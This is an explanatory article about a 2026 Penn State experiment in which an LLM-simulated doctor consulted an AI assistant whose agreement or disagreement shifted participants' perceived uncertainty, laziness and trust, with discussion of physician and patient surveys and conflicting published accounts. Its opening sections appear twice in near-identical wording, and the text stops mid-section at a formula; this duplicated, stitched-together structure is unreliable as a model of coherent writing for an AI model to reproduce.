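# The Penn State study of AI second opinions and patients' trust in doctors

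## What did the study ask, and why does the question arise now?

A second opinion on a doctor's diagnosis or proposed treatment has usually come from another doctor. An artificial intelligence (AI) system can now supply one while the patient is still talking to the first doctor, and Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked in *When AI Disagrees* how this affects the patient's trust. In their experiment, 135 people discussed stress with a chatbot that played a human doctor. At the end, the "doctor" offered to consult an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation. Participants found the recommendation more credible when the AI agreed. When it disagreed, they were less sure about the medicine and trusted the doctor less. One of the two responses also made the doctor seem lazy, but published accounts conflict over which one.

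The team came from communication research. Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, lists the first author, Cheng "Chris" Chen, as an assistant professor of emerging media and technology at Oregon State University. Yuan Sun works at the University of Florida and Mengqi Liao at the University of Georgia. All three earned their doctorates at Penn State, where the fourth author, S. Shyam Sundar, is a professor of media effects. Chen had worked on related questions before. Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications* mentions research on how patients view AI doctors that treat them as individuals. That background fits the team's choice to measure the impression a doctor makes and the trust that goes with it, rather than whether anyone's stress eased.

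The experiment first appeared in *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients' Trust* (2025), a paper by the same four researchers for the International Communication Association's June 2025 conference in Denver. The journal article followed in the June/July 2026 issue of the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, and Penn State issued its press release on 16 July. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026), a digest for clinicians, appeared on the website 2 Minute Medicine on 22 November.

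### Second opinions before AI

Jahanzeb (2026), in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, defines a traditional second opinion as independent guidance that a patient seeks from another physician in the same specialty, often intending to return to the first. Doctors, insurers and hospitals may also request one. Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a review of 33 studies, note that a doctor may refer a patient to a colleague, that many insurers require second opinions to cut costs, and that hospitals may want a second reading of scans or pathology samples.

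Disagreement is an ordinary outcome of all this. In the studies that Greenfield and colleagues gathered, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. For cancer, Jahanzeb cites an earlier review in which second opinions altered the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in anywhere from 12% to 69% of cases, a range so wide that it mostly tells us how much depends on the disease and the clinic. The effect on trust is not obviously bad either. Greenfield and colleagues raise the worry that a request for a second opinion may look like distrust and harm the relationship, but they also cite patients who said that getting one had strengthened their trust in the doctor treating them. (Their review left out psychiatry, so it is a loose guide to a consultation about stress.)

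Sundar says that a doctor who welcomed a second opinion used to mean "go to another doctor", whereas a physician can now get one from an AI assistant in the same session. This is more convenient, but it also changes the encounter between doctor and patient.

With an AI second opinion, a patient's doubts may come after the opinion rather than before it. People who seek a second doctor often have misgivings already. In the surveys that Jahanzeb reviewed, 10% to 24% of cancer patients gave dissatisfaction with their first clinician, a poor relationship or a lack of trust as a reason. In the Penn State experiment, the doctor offered the second opinion, so a patient who had been content could start to doubt the doctor after hearing that the AI assistant disagreed.

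The patient also hears both opinions in one sitting. A human second opinion comes after another appointment and is sometimes tactful. In a Dutch study of 26 cancer and blood specialists, also in Jahanzeb's review, doctors who gave second opinions avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relations with the referring physician. An AI assistant has no such relations to protect. Between 46% and 70% of the cancer patients in those surveys wanted the "best doctor", or expert guidance, or to know what other specialists would advise. Because an AI assistant has no career that patients can look up, they have less information for judging its advice and may rely on what they already believe about machines.

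### How common the situation is

Doctors' use of AI has grown quickly. *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, a press release from the American Medical Association (AMA), put the share of US physicians who use AI in their practices at 81%, up from 38% in 2023. The survey ran from 15 January to 2 February 2026 and reached 1,692 physicians. In the full results, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), however, the 81% represents "any awareness or use", combining 72% who use at least one kind of AI tool with 9% who are unsure which tools their practice offers. The 72% is more comparable to the earlier 38%, although the 2026 survey listed more tools than the earlier one.

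Most of this use has little to do with second opinions. The most common use, at 39%, is summarising medical research and standards of care, followed by discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), and billing codes and visit notes (28%). Only 17% of physicians reported using AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. That is the closest category to an AI second opinion, meaning an AI system's judgement on a recommendation that a doctor has already made. But a tool that suggests diagnoses before the doctor has settled on one is closer to a first opinion. The survey report has no figure for how often doctors pass an AI system's judgement on to patients. This is probably rare, given that only 9% of Americans aged 50 and over told AARP, an organisation for older people, that a provider had ever explained the use of AI in their care.

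The situation in the experiment already happens in a few clinics and could plausibly happen in most of them soon. Patients can also create a version of it without the doctor's help.

Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that 25% of US adults have used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice, which West Health (2026) puts at over 66 million people. Gallup and the health organisation West Health surveyed more than 5,500 adults between October and December 2025. An Associated Press story that PBS (2026) carried said roughly a quarter had done so within the past 30 days, which is narrower than Gallup's wording. Among those who had used AI this way in the past month, 59% said they did so to research on their own before seeing a doctor, and 56% after. Of these recent users, a third trusted the information, a third distrusted it, and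 only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy.

A newer Pew Research Center survey, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found in June 2026 that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 25% and 34% doesn't show how much use has grown. More relevant here, 22% of adults use a chatbot to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor. A chatbot that explains a diagnosis can easily cast doubt on it as well, even if the patient wasn't trying to check up on the doctor.

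Doctors hear little about their patients' use of AI. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so. Asked whether they want patients to use AI for second opinions on a diagnosis or treatment plan, 40% said never or rarely and 37% said sometimes or definitely. Because patients consult AI on their own, a doctor who never uses it may still have to explain why they disagree with it. The Penn State experiment did not test this case. Its doctor proposed consulting the AI, and patients may well judge a doctor who invites a second opinion differently from one who doesn't.

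### Why a patient's trust matters

The evidence partly supports the usual argument that patients who trust their doctor follow the doctor's advice and do better for it. In *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome*, Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues (2017) pooled 47 studies with 34,817 participants and calculated the correlation between trust and various outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. The correlation with patients' satisfaction was 0.57, which is large. For health behaviours such as taking medicines or attending screening, it was 0.14, which is small but clearly above zero. For objective measures such as blood pressure, it was −0.02, which means almost no relation.

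In *Relational Attributes Associated with Treatment Adherence*, Tian, Herger and colleagues (2026) reviewed 48 studies on whether patients stick to their treatment. Of those studies, 19 linked adherence to trust in the provider, 19 to shared decision-making and 33 to communication. These counts don't measure how much trust matters, and the review excluded patients with mental health conditions.

The direction of cause is also unclear, because few of the studies that Birkhäuer and colleagues pooled specified that they had measured trust before the outcome. Patients may follow advice because they trust the doctor, or they may come to trust a doctor whose advice has worked. I think these numbers show, at most, that trust makes patients more satisfied and perhaps somewhat more cooperative.

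## What did the study ask, and why does the question arise now?

A medical second opinion is a further judgement, usually from another doctor, on a diagnosis or treatment that one doctor has already proposed. An artificial intelligence (AI) system can now supply one while the patient is still talking to the first doctor. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked how this affects the patient's trust. They had 135 people discuss stress with a chatbot that played a human doctor. At the end, the "doctor" offered to consult an AI assistant, which either backed the recommendation or did not. Participants found the recommendation more credible when the AI agreed, and were less sure about the medicine and trusted the doctor less when it disagreed. One of the two verdicts also made the doctor seem lazy, but published accounts conflict over which one.

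The team came from communication research. Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, lists the first author, Cheng "Chris" Chen, as an assistant professor of emerging media and technology at Oregon State University. Yuan Sun works at the University of Florida and Mengqi Liao at the University of Georgia. All three earned their doctorates at Penn State, where the fourth author, S. Shyam Sundar, is a professor of media effects. Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications* mentions Chen's earlier research on how patients view their dealings with AI doctors. That background fits the team's decision to measure the impression a doctor makes and the trust that goes with it.

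The experiment first appeared in *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients’ Trust* (2025), a paper that the same four researchers wrote for the International Communication Association's June 2025 conference in Denver. The journal article followed in the June/July 2026 issue of the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, and Penn State issued its press release on 16 July. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) summarized the study for clinicians on the website 2 Minute Medicine on 22 November.

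### Second opinions before AI

Jahanzeb (2026), in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, defines a traditional second opinion as independent guidance that a patient seeks from another physician in the same specialty, often intending to return to the first. In *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a review of 33 studies, Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues (2021) note that a doctor may also refer a patient to a colleague for further advice, that many insurers require second opinions to cut costs, and that hospitals may want a second reading of scans or pathology samples.

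It is not unusual for a second doctor to disagree with the first. In the studies that Greenfield and colleagues gathered, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. For cancer, Jahanzeb cites an earlier review in which second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12% to 69% of cases, a range too wide to give a typical figure. Greenfield and colleagues note that asking for a second opinion may look like distrust and harm the relationship, but they also cite patients who said that getting one had strengthened their trust in the doctor treating them. Their review excluded psychiatry, so it is only a rough guide to a consultation about stress.

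According to Sundar, a doctor who welcomed a second opinion used to mean "go to another doctor", whereas a physician can now get one from an AI assistant in the same session. This is more convenient, but it also changes how the doctor and patient interact.

With an AI second opinion, a patient's doubts may come after the opinion instead of before it. People who seek out a second doctor often have misgivings already. In the surveys that Jahanzeb reviewed, 10% to 24% of cancer patients cited dissatisfaction with their first clinician, a poor relationship or a lack of trust as a reason. In the Penn State experiment, the doctor offered the second opinion, so a patient who had been content could start to doubt the doctor after hearing that the AI assistant disagreed.

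The patient also hears both opinions in one sitting, whereas a second opinion from another doctor requires another appointment. Doctors are sometimes tactful, too. In a Dutch study of 26 cancer and blood specialists, also in Jahanzeb's review, doctors who gave second opinions avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relations with the referring physician, a concern that a computer program doesn't have. Between 46% and 70% of the cancer patients in those surveys wanted the "best doctor", or expert guidance, or to know what other specialists would advise. An AI assistant has no career that a patient can look up, so the patient has less to judge it by and may rely on what they already believe about machines.

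### How common the situation is

Doctors' use of AI has grown quickly. AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, a press release from the American Medical Association, put the share of US physicians who use AI in their practices at 81%, up from 38% in 2023. The survey ran from 15 January to 2 February 2026 and reached 1,692 physicians. In the full results, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the 81% is labeled "any awareness or use" and combines the 72% who use at least one kind of AI tool with the 9% who are unsure which tools their practice offers. The 72% is fairer to compare with the 38%, but even that comparison is imperfect because the list of tools had grown since the earlier survey.

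Most of this use has little to do with second opinions. The most common use, at 39%, is summarising medical research and standards of care, followed by discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes at 30%. Only 17% of physicians reported using AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. That is the closest category to an AI second opinion, meaning an AI system's judgement on a recommendation that a doctor has already made. But a tool that suggests diagnoses before the doctor has settled on one gives something closer to a first opinion. The survey report has no figure for how often doctors tell patients what an AI system concluded. This is probably rare at present, since only 9% of Americans aged 50 and over told AARP, an organisation for older people, that a provider had ever explained the use of AI in their care.

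Patients can also get an AI opinion without the doctor's help. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 25% of US adults have used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice. Gallup and the health organisation West Health surveyed more than 5,500 adults between October and December 2025 to get this figure, which West Health (2026) equates to over 66 million people. An Associated Press story carried by PBS (2026) said that roughly a quarter had used AI this way within the past 30 days, a narrower claim than Gallup's own wording. Among those who had used it in the past month, 59% said they did so to research on their own before seeing a doctor, and 56% after. A third of these users trusted the information, a third distrusted it, and only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy.

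Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a newer and higher figure. In June 2026, 34% of adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 25% and 34% does not measure growth. More relevant here, 22% of adults use a chatbot to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor. A chatbot that explains a diagnosis can easily cast doubt on it as well, even if the patient only wanted to learn more and not to check up on the doctor.

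Doctors hear about little of this. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, while 8% said most of their patients told them so. Physicians are also split on whether patients should use AI for second opinions on a diagnosis or treatment plan, which 40% would never or rarely want and 37% would sometimes or definitely want. A doctor who never consults an AI system may therefore still have to explain a disagreement with one. The Penn State experiment did not test that case, because its doctor proposed consulting the AI, and a patient may well judge a doctor differently for inviting a second opinion.

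### Why a patient's trust matters

The usual argument is that patients who trust their doctor follow the doctor's advice and do better as a result. The evidence supports part of this. *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) pooled 47 studies with 34,817 participants and calculated how strongly trust correlated with various outcomes. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, the correlation was large for patients' satisfaction (0.57), small but clearly above zero for health behaviours such as taking medicines (0.14), and effectively zero for objective measures such as blood pressure (−0.02).

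*Relational Attributes Associated with Treatment Adherence* (Tian, Herger and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 studies on whether patients stick to their treatment. Of these, 19 linked adherence to trust in the provider, and 33 linked it to communication. These counts do not show how much trust matters, and the review excluded patients with mental health conditions.

The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because only four of the studies that Birkhäuer and colleagues pooled reported measuring trust before the outcome. Patients may follow advice because they trust the doctor, or they may come to trust a doctor whose advice has worked. A fall in trust is a reason to expect less satisfied patients, and perhaps less cooperative ones, but it is weak grounds for predicting worse health.

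### Some terms

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly, which lets it hold a conversation. The doctor in the experiment, "Dr. Alex", was an LLM chatbot instructed to play a human physician, hence the phrase "LLM-simulated doctor". The AI assistant that gave the second opinion was called "CareBot".

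Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is the belief that the doctor is competent. Affective trust is feeling safe with the doctor, and behavioural trust is being willing to act on the advice. These can come apart, as anyone knows who has liked a doctor and left the pills in the cupboard. Other researchers draw part of the same distinction: Chen and Lu (2026), in *Do Mildly Ill Patients Really Need an Offline Doctor?*, separate cognition-based from affect-based trust in their work on AI diagnosis. (That Chen is Aihui Chen, a different person.)

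The experiment also examined impressions that might affect trust. Recommendation credibility is how believable the patient finds the advice, as distinct from the doctor. Perceived medical uncertainty is how unsure the patient feels about what is wrong or what to do, and perceived laziness is the impression that the doctor is avoiding effort. Researchers call such an impression a mediator when they think a cause works through it. For example, CareBot's disagreement might make the patient less sure what to do, which could then lower trust in Dr. Alex. A moderator is a characteristic that makes an effect stronger or weaker for some people. The main moderator in this study was anthropomorphism, or how human-like Dr. Alex seemed to each participant.

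In a randomised experiment, chance decides which version of events each participant gets. With enough people, the groups start out much alike, so a difference between them at the end comes from the version they got or from luck. This reasoning applies only to what is randomly assigned. Researchers cannot assign a participant to find Dr. Alex human-like, and people who do may differ from the rest in other ways. The step from a mediator to trust has the same limitation, and the article's abstract appropriately describes the changes in perception as "associated with" trust.

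Many experiments on patients and medical AI use vignettes. People read about an imagined situation, which the researchers vary at random, and say how they would react. These experiments are cheap and can reach thousands of people, but the participants aren't responding to their own symptoms or talking to a doctor. In the Penn State study, participants described the stresses of their daily lives to Dr. Alex and received a recommendation about their own situation.

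## How was the experiment run, and can a chatbot stand in for a doctor?

The researchers invited 135 US adults to an online therapy session with Dr. Alex, a chatbot. The participant and Dr. Alex first identified and discussed what caused stress in the participant's daily life. Dr. Alex then gave a brief session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and recommended CBT as a suitable approach for that person. According to Penn State, Dr. Alex next offered a second opinion from CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation. After the session, participants answered questions about the recommendation, their impressions of the doctor and their trust in the doctor.

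CBT is a talking therapy based on the idea that thoughts, feelings and behaviour influence one another. For example, if someone lies awake worrying about a deadline, a therapist might help them spell out the thought behind the worry ("if this is late, I'll lose my job"), compare it with what happened the last time they were late, and try a different response, such as asking for an extra day. A full course usually takes several sessions with exercises in between, so Dr. Alex could offer only a small sample of it. CBT is also a very conventional recommendation. According to Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), internet-based CBT with a therapist's support is well established as an effective treatment for social anxiety disorder, a more serious problem than everyday stress.

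CareBot was therefore disagreeing about a treatment, and a fairly safe one. Sundar refers to the AI agreeing or disagreeing with the doctor's "diagnosis", but Penn State's description of the session doesn't include one. Participants had also just tried CBT themselves, so they could judge CareBot's disagreement by whether they had found the therapy useful. Patients rarely have that kind of evidence when a doctor proposes an operation.

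The disagreement was probably unrelated to whether CBT suited the participant. Chen and colleagues' article discusses using language models for "message manipulation", which means deliberately varying what participants read. Researchers normally assign the messages at random in such experiments, but neither of the team's abstracts describes how the assignment worked.

Besides the three kinds of trust, the published results cover recommendation credibility, perceived medical uncertainty, perceived laziness and how human-like Dr. Alex seemed. Participants must also have reported their beliefs about machines, since Penn State gives a separate result for those who think AI is more accurate, objective and precise than people. In the 2025 conference abstract, Chen and colleagues also list the doctor's professional autonomy, roughly how far the doctor seems to exercise independent judgement. The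 journal abstract omits autonomy and includes recommendation credibility instead. The team may have just chosen different measures to fit into a short summary, or the analysis may have changed between the two versions.

Penn State mentions only questions asked after the session. If there were none before it, "reduced trust" means that participants who heard disagreement reported less trust than other participants did, and the researchers did not measure whether any individual's trust fell. The accounts also don't mention any follow-up to see who took up cognitive behavioral therapy.

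### Details missing from the public accounts

The two abstracts and the press release leave out several details that affect how to read the results, most importantly whether some participants had a doctor who consulted nobody. If there were only two groups, and those who heard agreement found the recommendation more credible than those who heard disagreement, agreement may have raised its credibility, disagreement may have lowered it, or both. A third group with no second opinion would separate these possibilities and show whether the offer to consult an AI system affects trust by itself. The journal abstract attributes some changes to agreement and others to disagreement, which suggests there was a third group but doesn't confirm it.

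Penn State uses the word "option," so participants may have been able to decline CareBot's second opinion. If so, those who heard it chose to, and they may already have been more curious about AI or less sure of Dr. Alex. The comparison between agreement and disagreement could still be valid if CareBot's verdict was assigned at random, but the results would apply only to people who want an AI second opinion. Using the people who declined as the comparison group would be a bigger problem, because they would differ from the others in more than what they had heard.

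It is also unclear what the researchers told participants about Dr. Alex. Penn State writes of patients who "think a 'human' doctor consults an AI system", which suggests that at least some thought Dr. Alex was a person. They may equally have known about the role-play and gone along with it. Chen says that more than half of participants perceived the simulated doctor as human-like, but people can find a chatbot human-like while knowing it is a chatbot.

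What people expect from help depends partly on who they believe is giving it. In the study that Stockholm University describes, participants expected to improve more with a human therapist, although their social anxiety fell almost as much when AI provided the feedback. If the Penn State participants knew that Dr. Alex was software, they saw one program contradict another. I doubt this feels the same as seeing a program contradict one's own doctor.

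CareBot's wording also matters, because a patient has more to weigh when a disagreement comes with reasons or an alternative treatment. If the disagreeing message was longer or blunter than the agreeing one, that difference could explain part of the effect. None of the accounts includes a reply from Dr. Alex, either. A real doctor would normally respond to an AI system's objection, and a patient could take silence to mean that the doctor had no answer.

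The accounts also omit the language model, its instructions and the questionnaire's scales. Other researchers would need the model and the instructions to repeat the experiment, since models differ in how human they sound and companies replace them often. A claim like "more than half" depends on which ratings the team counted as human-like. If participants rated Dr. Alex's human-likeness after hearing from CareBot, its verdict may also have changed their ratings.

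### Why the team simulated the doctor

According to Penn State, the researchers used a chatbot because they thought it impractical to recruit a team of human doctors who would all treat tens or hundreds of patients with the same clinical practice and communication style. Doctors get tired, and some are warmer than others. They might also behave differently if they knew that CareBot was about to contradict them. A vignette avoids these problems by giving everyone the same text, but it can't respond to what a participant says. With a chatbot, the team could give Dr. Alex one set of instructions and still let each participant talk about their own life.

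The consistency is only partial, because a language model writes new sentences for every participant, so probably no two people had the same conversation. If participants were randomly assigned the verdict they heard, these differences should roughly even out between the groups, and the main drawback is some extra noise in the results.

However, random assignment can't correct a weakness that all the conversations share. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which psychologists scored a chatbot's CBT sessions on a scale for human therapists. The chatbot showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques consistently to the individual. If Dr. Alex had the same profile, participants met a doctor who was kinder than many but less skilled at therapy. Some of them may have had good reason to doubt that CBT suited them before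 CareBot was involved.

### An earlier Dr. Alex

Cheng Chen and Sundar had used a "Dr. Alex" before, in an experiment led by Jin Chen with colleagues at Penn State and the University of California, Santa Barbara. *Do You Feel Special When an AI Doctor Remembers You?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether patients like a doctor, human or AI, to remember them. The team wrote five scripted chatbots, three for a first online visit about Covid-19 and two for a second visit about ten days later. They randomly assigned each participant a doctor that claimed to be a human, an AI system or a human with an AI assistant. The supposedly human Dr. Alex had a medical degree from 2005 and a specialism in lung medicine. At the second visit, the doctor either greeted the patient by name and recalled earlier answers or asked for the same information again.

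Of the 295 people who took part in the first visit, 223 came back. The researchers excluded those who failed an attention check and analysed the answers of the remaining 212. Of the 69 participants whose doctor was supposed to be human, 54 (78%) thought they had chatted with an AI doctor, so the disguise had not worked.

The researchers suspected that participants could tell they were talking to chatbots. Every reply arrived after two seconds, however long it was, and the advice was much the same at both visits. The human doctor also had few visible signs of being human, such as a photograph. Sundar tentatively added, in Penn State's *Patients may not take advice from AI doctors who know their names*, that people had grown used to online care during the pandemic and may have expected a richer interaction. The study had no open-ended questions that could have tested these explanations.

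Because of this failure, Chen and colleagues analysed the data twice, once by the doctor they had assigned and once by the doctor each participant believed they had met. In both analyses, being remembered made patients more willing to follow a human doctor's advice and less willing to follow an AI doctor's. The evidence for this was weak. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about 9% of the time in the first analysis and 3.6% in the second, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The stronger result also came from the analysis that grouped participants by their own beliefs about the doctor rather than by random assignment.

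The 2021 chatbot asked eight questions about Covid-19, and six of them accepted only "yes", "no" or "hard to say". An LLM removes most of that rigidity, so using one was a sensible response to the earlier failure. More than half of participants saw the new Dr. Alex as human-like. This may be an improvement, but the figure isn't directly comparable with the 2021 one, because participants then said what type of doctor they had just chatted with, not how human the doctor seemed.

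*When an AI Doctor Gets Personal* (2024), which came between the two studies, was another experiment with human, AI and AI-assisted doctors. It measured how much effort the doctor seemed to make, which is close to the opposite of perceived laziness. When an AI doctor brought up what it knew of a patient's social life, it seemed to be making more effort and the patient was more satisfied, but only if the patient had control over their privacy. According to Penn State, the researchers let half the patients choose whether to save their information to the platform. Patients felt close to a human doctor even without the personal details or the privacy control.

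### How good a substitute is it?

An LLM seems a reasonable substitute for an unfamiliar doctor in a chat window, where a real physician would also communicate only in text. In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people evaluated medical answers written by either a doctor or a language model and could not effectively distinguish between them. Those were single answers, though, and a whole conversation gives the patient more chances to notice something odd. Chen makes a related point about online services that hide or blur the doctor's identity: "Patients may perceive AI as human or human as AI." An LLM is a much weaker substitute for a doctor seen in person, whose face and manner are part of what the patient trusts.

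LLM substitutes for people have a known problem, which is that they vary too little. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* used language models to play patients who asked another model for help. It tested 30 pairings of medical scenario and helper model, with ten conversations for each. In 26 of the pairings, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong about what to do next. Their average scores only weakly predicted those of real people. The Penn State experiment is less exposed to this problem because its patients were real and it measured their reactions. But real doctors also vary, with some getting defensive when contradicted and others getting curious, and a single chatbot with a single set of instructions can't represent that range.

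A more serious problem is that some participants did not see Dr. Alex as human-like. Penn State reports that CareBot's verdict had its effects only when the doctor seemed more human-like. It is encouraging that the effects appeared where the simulation was convincing, but this also means that the findings rest on part of an already small sample. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues acknowledge the limitations of having LLMs impersonate human professionals and the limited generalisability of findings from LLM role-play.

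The stakes would have been low even if the chatbot had imitated a doctor perfectly. The participants had accepted an invitation to a study, and at worst, bad advice would have wasted some of their time on CBT. Someone deciding about chemotherapy has far more reason to be alarmed when an AI system disagrees with their doctor, but also more reason to look into the disagreement before blaming the doctor. It is hard to guess which reaction would be stronger.

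Participants also had no history with Dr. Alex and no next appointment. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, people who had known their physicians for a long time tended to trust them whatever tools they used. One said that their feeling about the doctor was "based on personal interaction". They were discussing doctors who use AI, not AI that contradicts a doctor, but the same loyalty would probably soften the effect of a disagreement. If so, the experiment overstates how much trust an established family doctor would lose and is more accurate for a first appointment online.

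## What did the study find, and why do accounts of it differ?

The 2025 conference abstract, the 2026 journal abstract and the press release all report that medical uncertainty rose when CareBot disagreed with Dr. Alex. Their accounts of the other results are less consistent.

| | Chen and colleagues, conference abstract (2025) | Chen and colleagues, journal abstract (2026) | Penn State, press release (2026) |
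|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation credibility | No result | Higher after agreement | Higher after agreement |
| Perceived medical uncertainty | Higher after disagreement | Higher after disagreement | Higher after disagreement |
| Perceived laziness | Higher after agreement | Higher after agreement | Higher after disagreement |
| Doctor's professional autonomy | Lower after disagreement | No result | No result |
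| Trust in the doctor | No result | Lower after disagreement, by way of uncertainty | No separate result |

Each entry shows only the direction of a change, because neither the abstracts nor the press release gives averages, group sizes or effect sizes. The missing sizes matter most for "laziness" because it is such a harsh word. If participants rated the doctor's laziness from 1 to 7, a rise from 1.5 to 2.1 and a rise from 4.5 to 5.1 would both count as an increase, but in the first case hardly anyone would think Dr. Alex was lazy.

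### Credibility and uncertainty

In Penn State's release, Sundar says credibility and certainty both rose when CareBot agreed with the doctor and both fell when it disagreed. The journal abstract links agreement only to higher credibility, and disagreement only to higher uncertainty. It doesn't report that agreement made anyone more certain or that disagreement made the advice less believable.

With only two groups, the two descriptions would mean the same thing. If a third group heard no second opinion, the narrower one would mean that disagreement could leave patients unsure what to do without making the doctor's advice less believable to them. Someone who has just tried CBT and liked it might well react that way, thinking that it sounds sensible but something else might work better.

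Sundar also speaks of the doctor's credibility, whereas the journal abstract reports the credibility of the recommendation. A patient can believe advice because an AI has confirmed it without thinking better of the doctor who gave it. *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, a separate study with 415 participants, is a reason to distinguish the two. Participants saw a doctor's profile stating that the doctor's diagnoses agreed 90% of the time with either AI systems or human experts, and neither statement significantly changed the doctor's credibility overall. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a track record on a profile is very different from a second opinion on one's own treatment.

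### Did trust fall?

Of the three texts in the table, only the journal abstract reports lower trust. The press release mentions trust in its headline, but the findings it lists are about credibility, uncertainty and laziness. The conference abstract includes a question about trust, but the results given in answer are about uncertainty, autonomy and laziness.

The journal abstract contains no direct comparison of trust between participants who heard agreement and those who heard disagreement. According to the abstract, disagreement increased uncertainty and "subsequently" reduced trust, which most likely describes an indirect effect. To estimate an indirect effect, researchers work out how much disagreement raised uncertainty and how much lower trust was among participants who felt more uncertain, then multiply the two.

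In a made-up example, disagreement raises uncertainty by 0.5 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average), and each extra standard deviation of uncertainty goes with 0.4 standard deviations less trust. The indirect effect is 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2, a fall in trust of 0.2 standard deviations.

A team can find an indirect effect like this without finding any difference in average trust between the groups, partly because a difference of 0.2 is hard to detect directly in a small sample and partly because disagreement may also raise trust in some other way. For instance, a few participants may have admired a doctor for letting a machine disagree, which would partly offset the loss of trust.

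The second step is weaker than the first, because the researchers couldn't assign participants to feel uncertain. A participant who found the session irritating could have rated both their certainty and their trust low, and someone who distrusted Dr. Alex from the start may have felt unsure because of it. The analysis would give much the same result in either case.

According to the journal abstract, agreement between the AI and the doctor had "mixed effects". Higher credibility should raise trust in the doctor, but an impression of laziness should lower it, so the two could cancel out. There is no claim in either abstract or the press release that agreement raised trust overall. The evidence that disagreement lowers trust in a doctor is therefore indirect, and the evidence that agreement raises it is even weaker.

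The journal abstract links the changed perceptions to all three kinds of trust but doesn't specify which perception went with which kind. A patient who thinks a doctor is lazy could plausibly feel less cared for without thinking the doctor any less competent, but the abstract has only one sentence on the matter, which isn't enough to confirm this.

### Which verdict made the doctor seem lazy?

Both abstracts say that agreement made the doctor seem lazier, but the press release and the headline of Shannon's report for 2 Minute Medicine say that disagreement did.

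The simplest explanation is a mistake in the press release. "Mixed effects" are hard to summarise for the public, and a writer could easily have oversimplified them. The release refers to "the positive effects of AI agreement and the negative effects of AI disagreement", a description that omits the harm the journal abstract attributes to agreement.

But a writer's slip doesn't explain everything. In the same release, Sundar, one of the study's four authors, suggests that doctors can seem less lazy by pointing out the disagreement and showing that they are handling it. This advice makes most sense if disagreement had made the doctor seem lazy.

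Shannon's report uses the phrases "LLM-simulated doctor" and "stress-management therapy session", which match the journal abstract almost exactly. The press release has "AI-simulated doctor" and "online therapy session" instead. Shannon, a physician, had therefore probably seen the abstract or the article, not just the release. If so, the headline could reflect a result in the body of the article that the abstract leaves out. It could also combine the abstract's vocabulary with the release's account of the findings.

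An outdated draft probably doesn't explain why the accounts differ. A curriculum vitae by Sundar (2026), dated 14 May, lists the article with its volume and article number, so whoever wrote the press release two months later could have used the final version. Even the oldest version of the findings, the conference abstract, attributes the negative effect to agreement.

Both claims could also be true if the study included a third group that heard no second opinion. For example, that group might have given the doctor an average laziness rating of 2.0, compared with 2.6 among participants who heard agreement and 2.5 among those who heard disagreement. Either verdict would then have raised perceived laziness, perhaps because a doctor who consults a machine seems to be handing over some of the work. With groups this small, the rise to 2.6 might be statistically significant and the rise to 2.5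 fall just short, and a short abstract would mention only the first. If there were only two groups, one average would be higher than the other, and either the abstracts or the press release must have the direction wrong.

The journal abstract deserves more weight. The researchers signed it, the journal's reviewers could check it against the full results, and it matches the abstract the same team presented at a conference a year earlier. Both abstracts almost certainly describe the same experiment, so the match isn't independent confirmation, but it does make a writing error less likely, since the team would have had to make it twice. Agreement therefore probably did make Dr. Alex seem lazier. Whether disagreement did too is still unclear, and the average laziness rating in each group would settle it.

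If agreement makes a doctor look lazy, the problem will be common, because a competent doctor and a competent AI system should agree most of the time, and explaining disagreements won't help. If disagreement is the cause, the problem is rarer and a good explanation might fix it.

### How much can 135 people reveal?

Small samples can miss real effects, and they also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how small a difference an experiment can reliably detect:

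smallest reliably detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)
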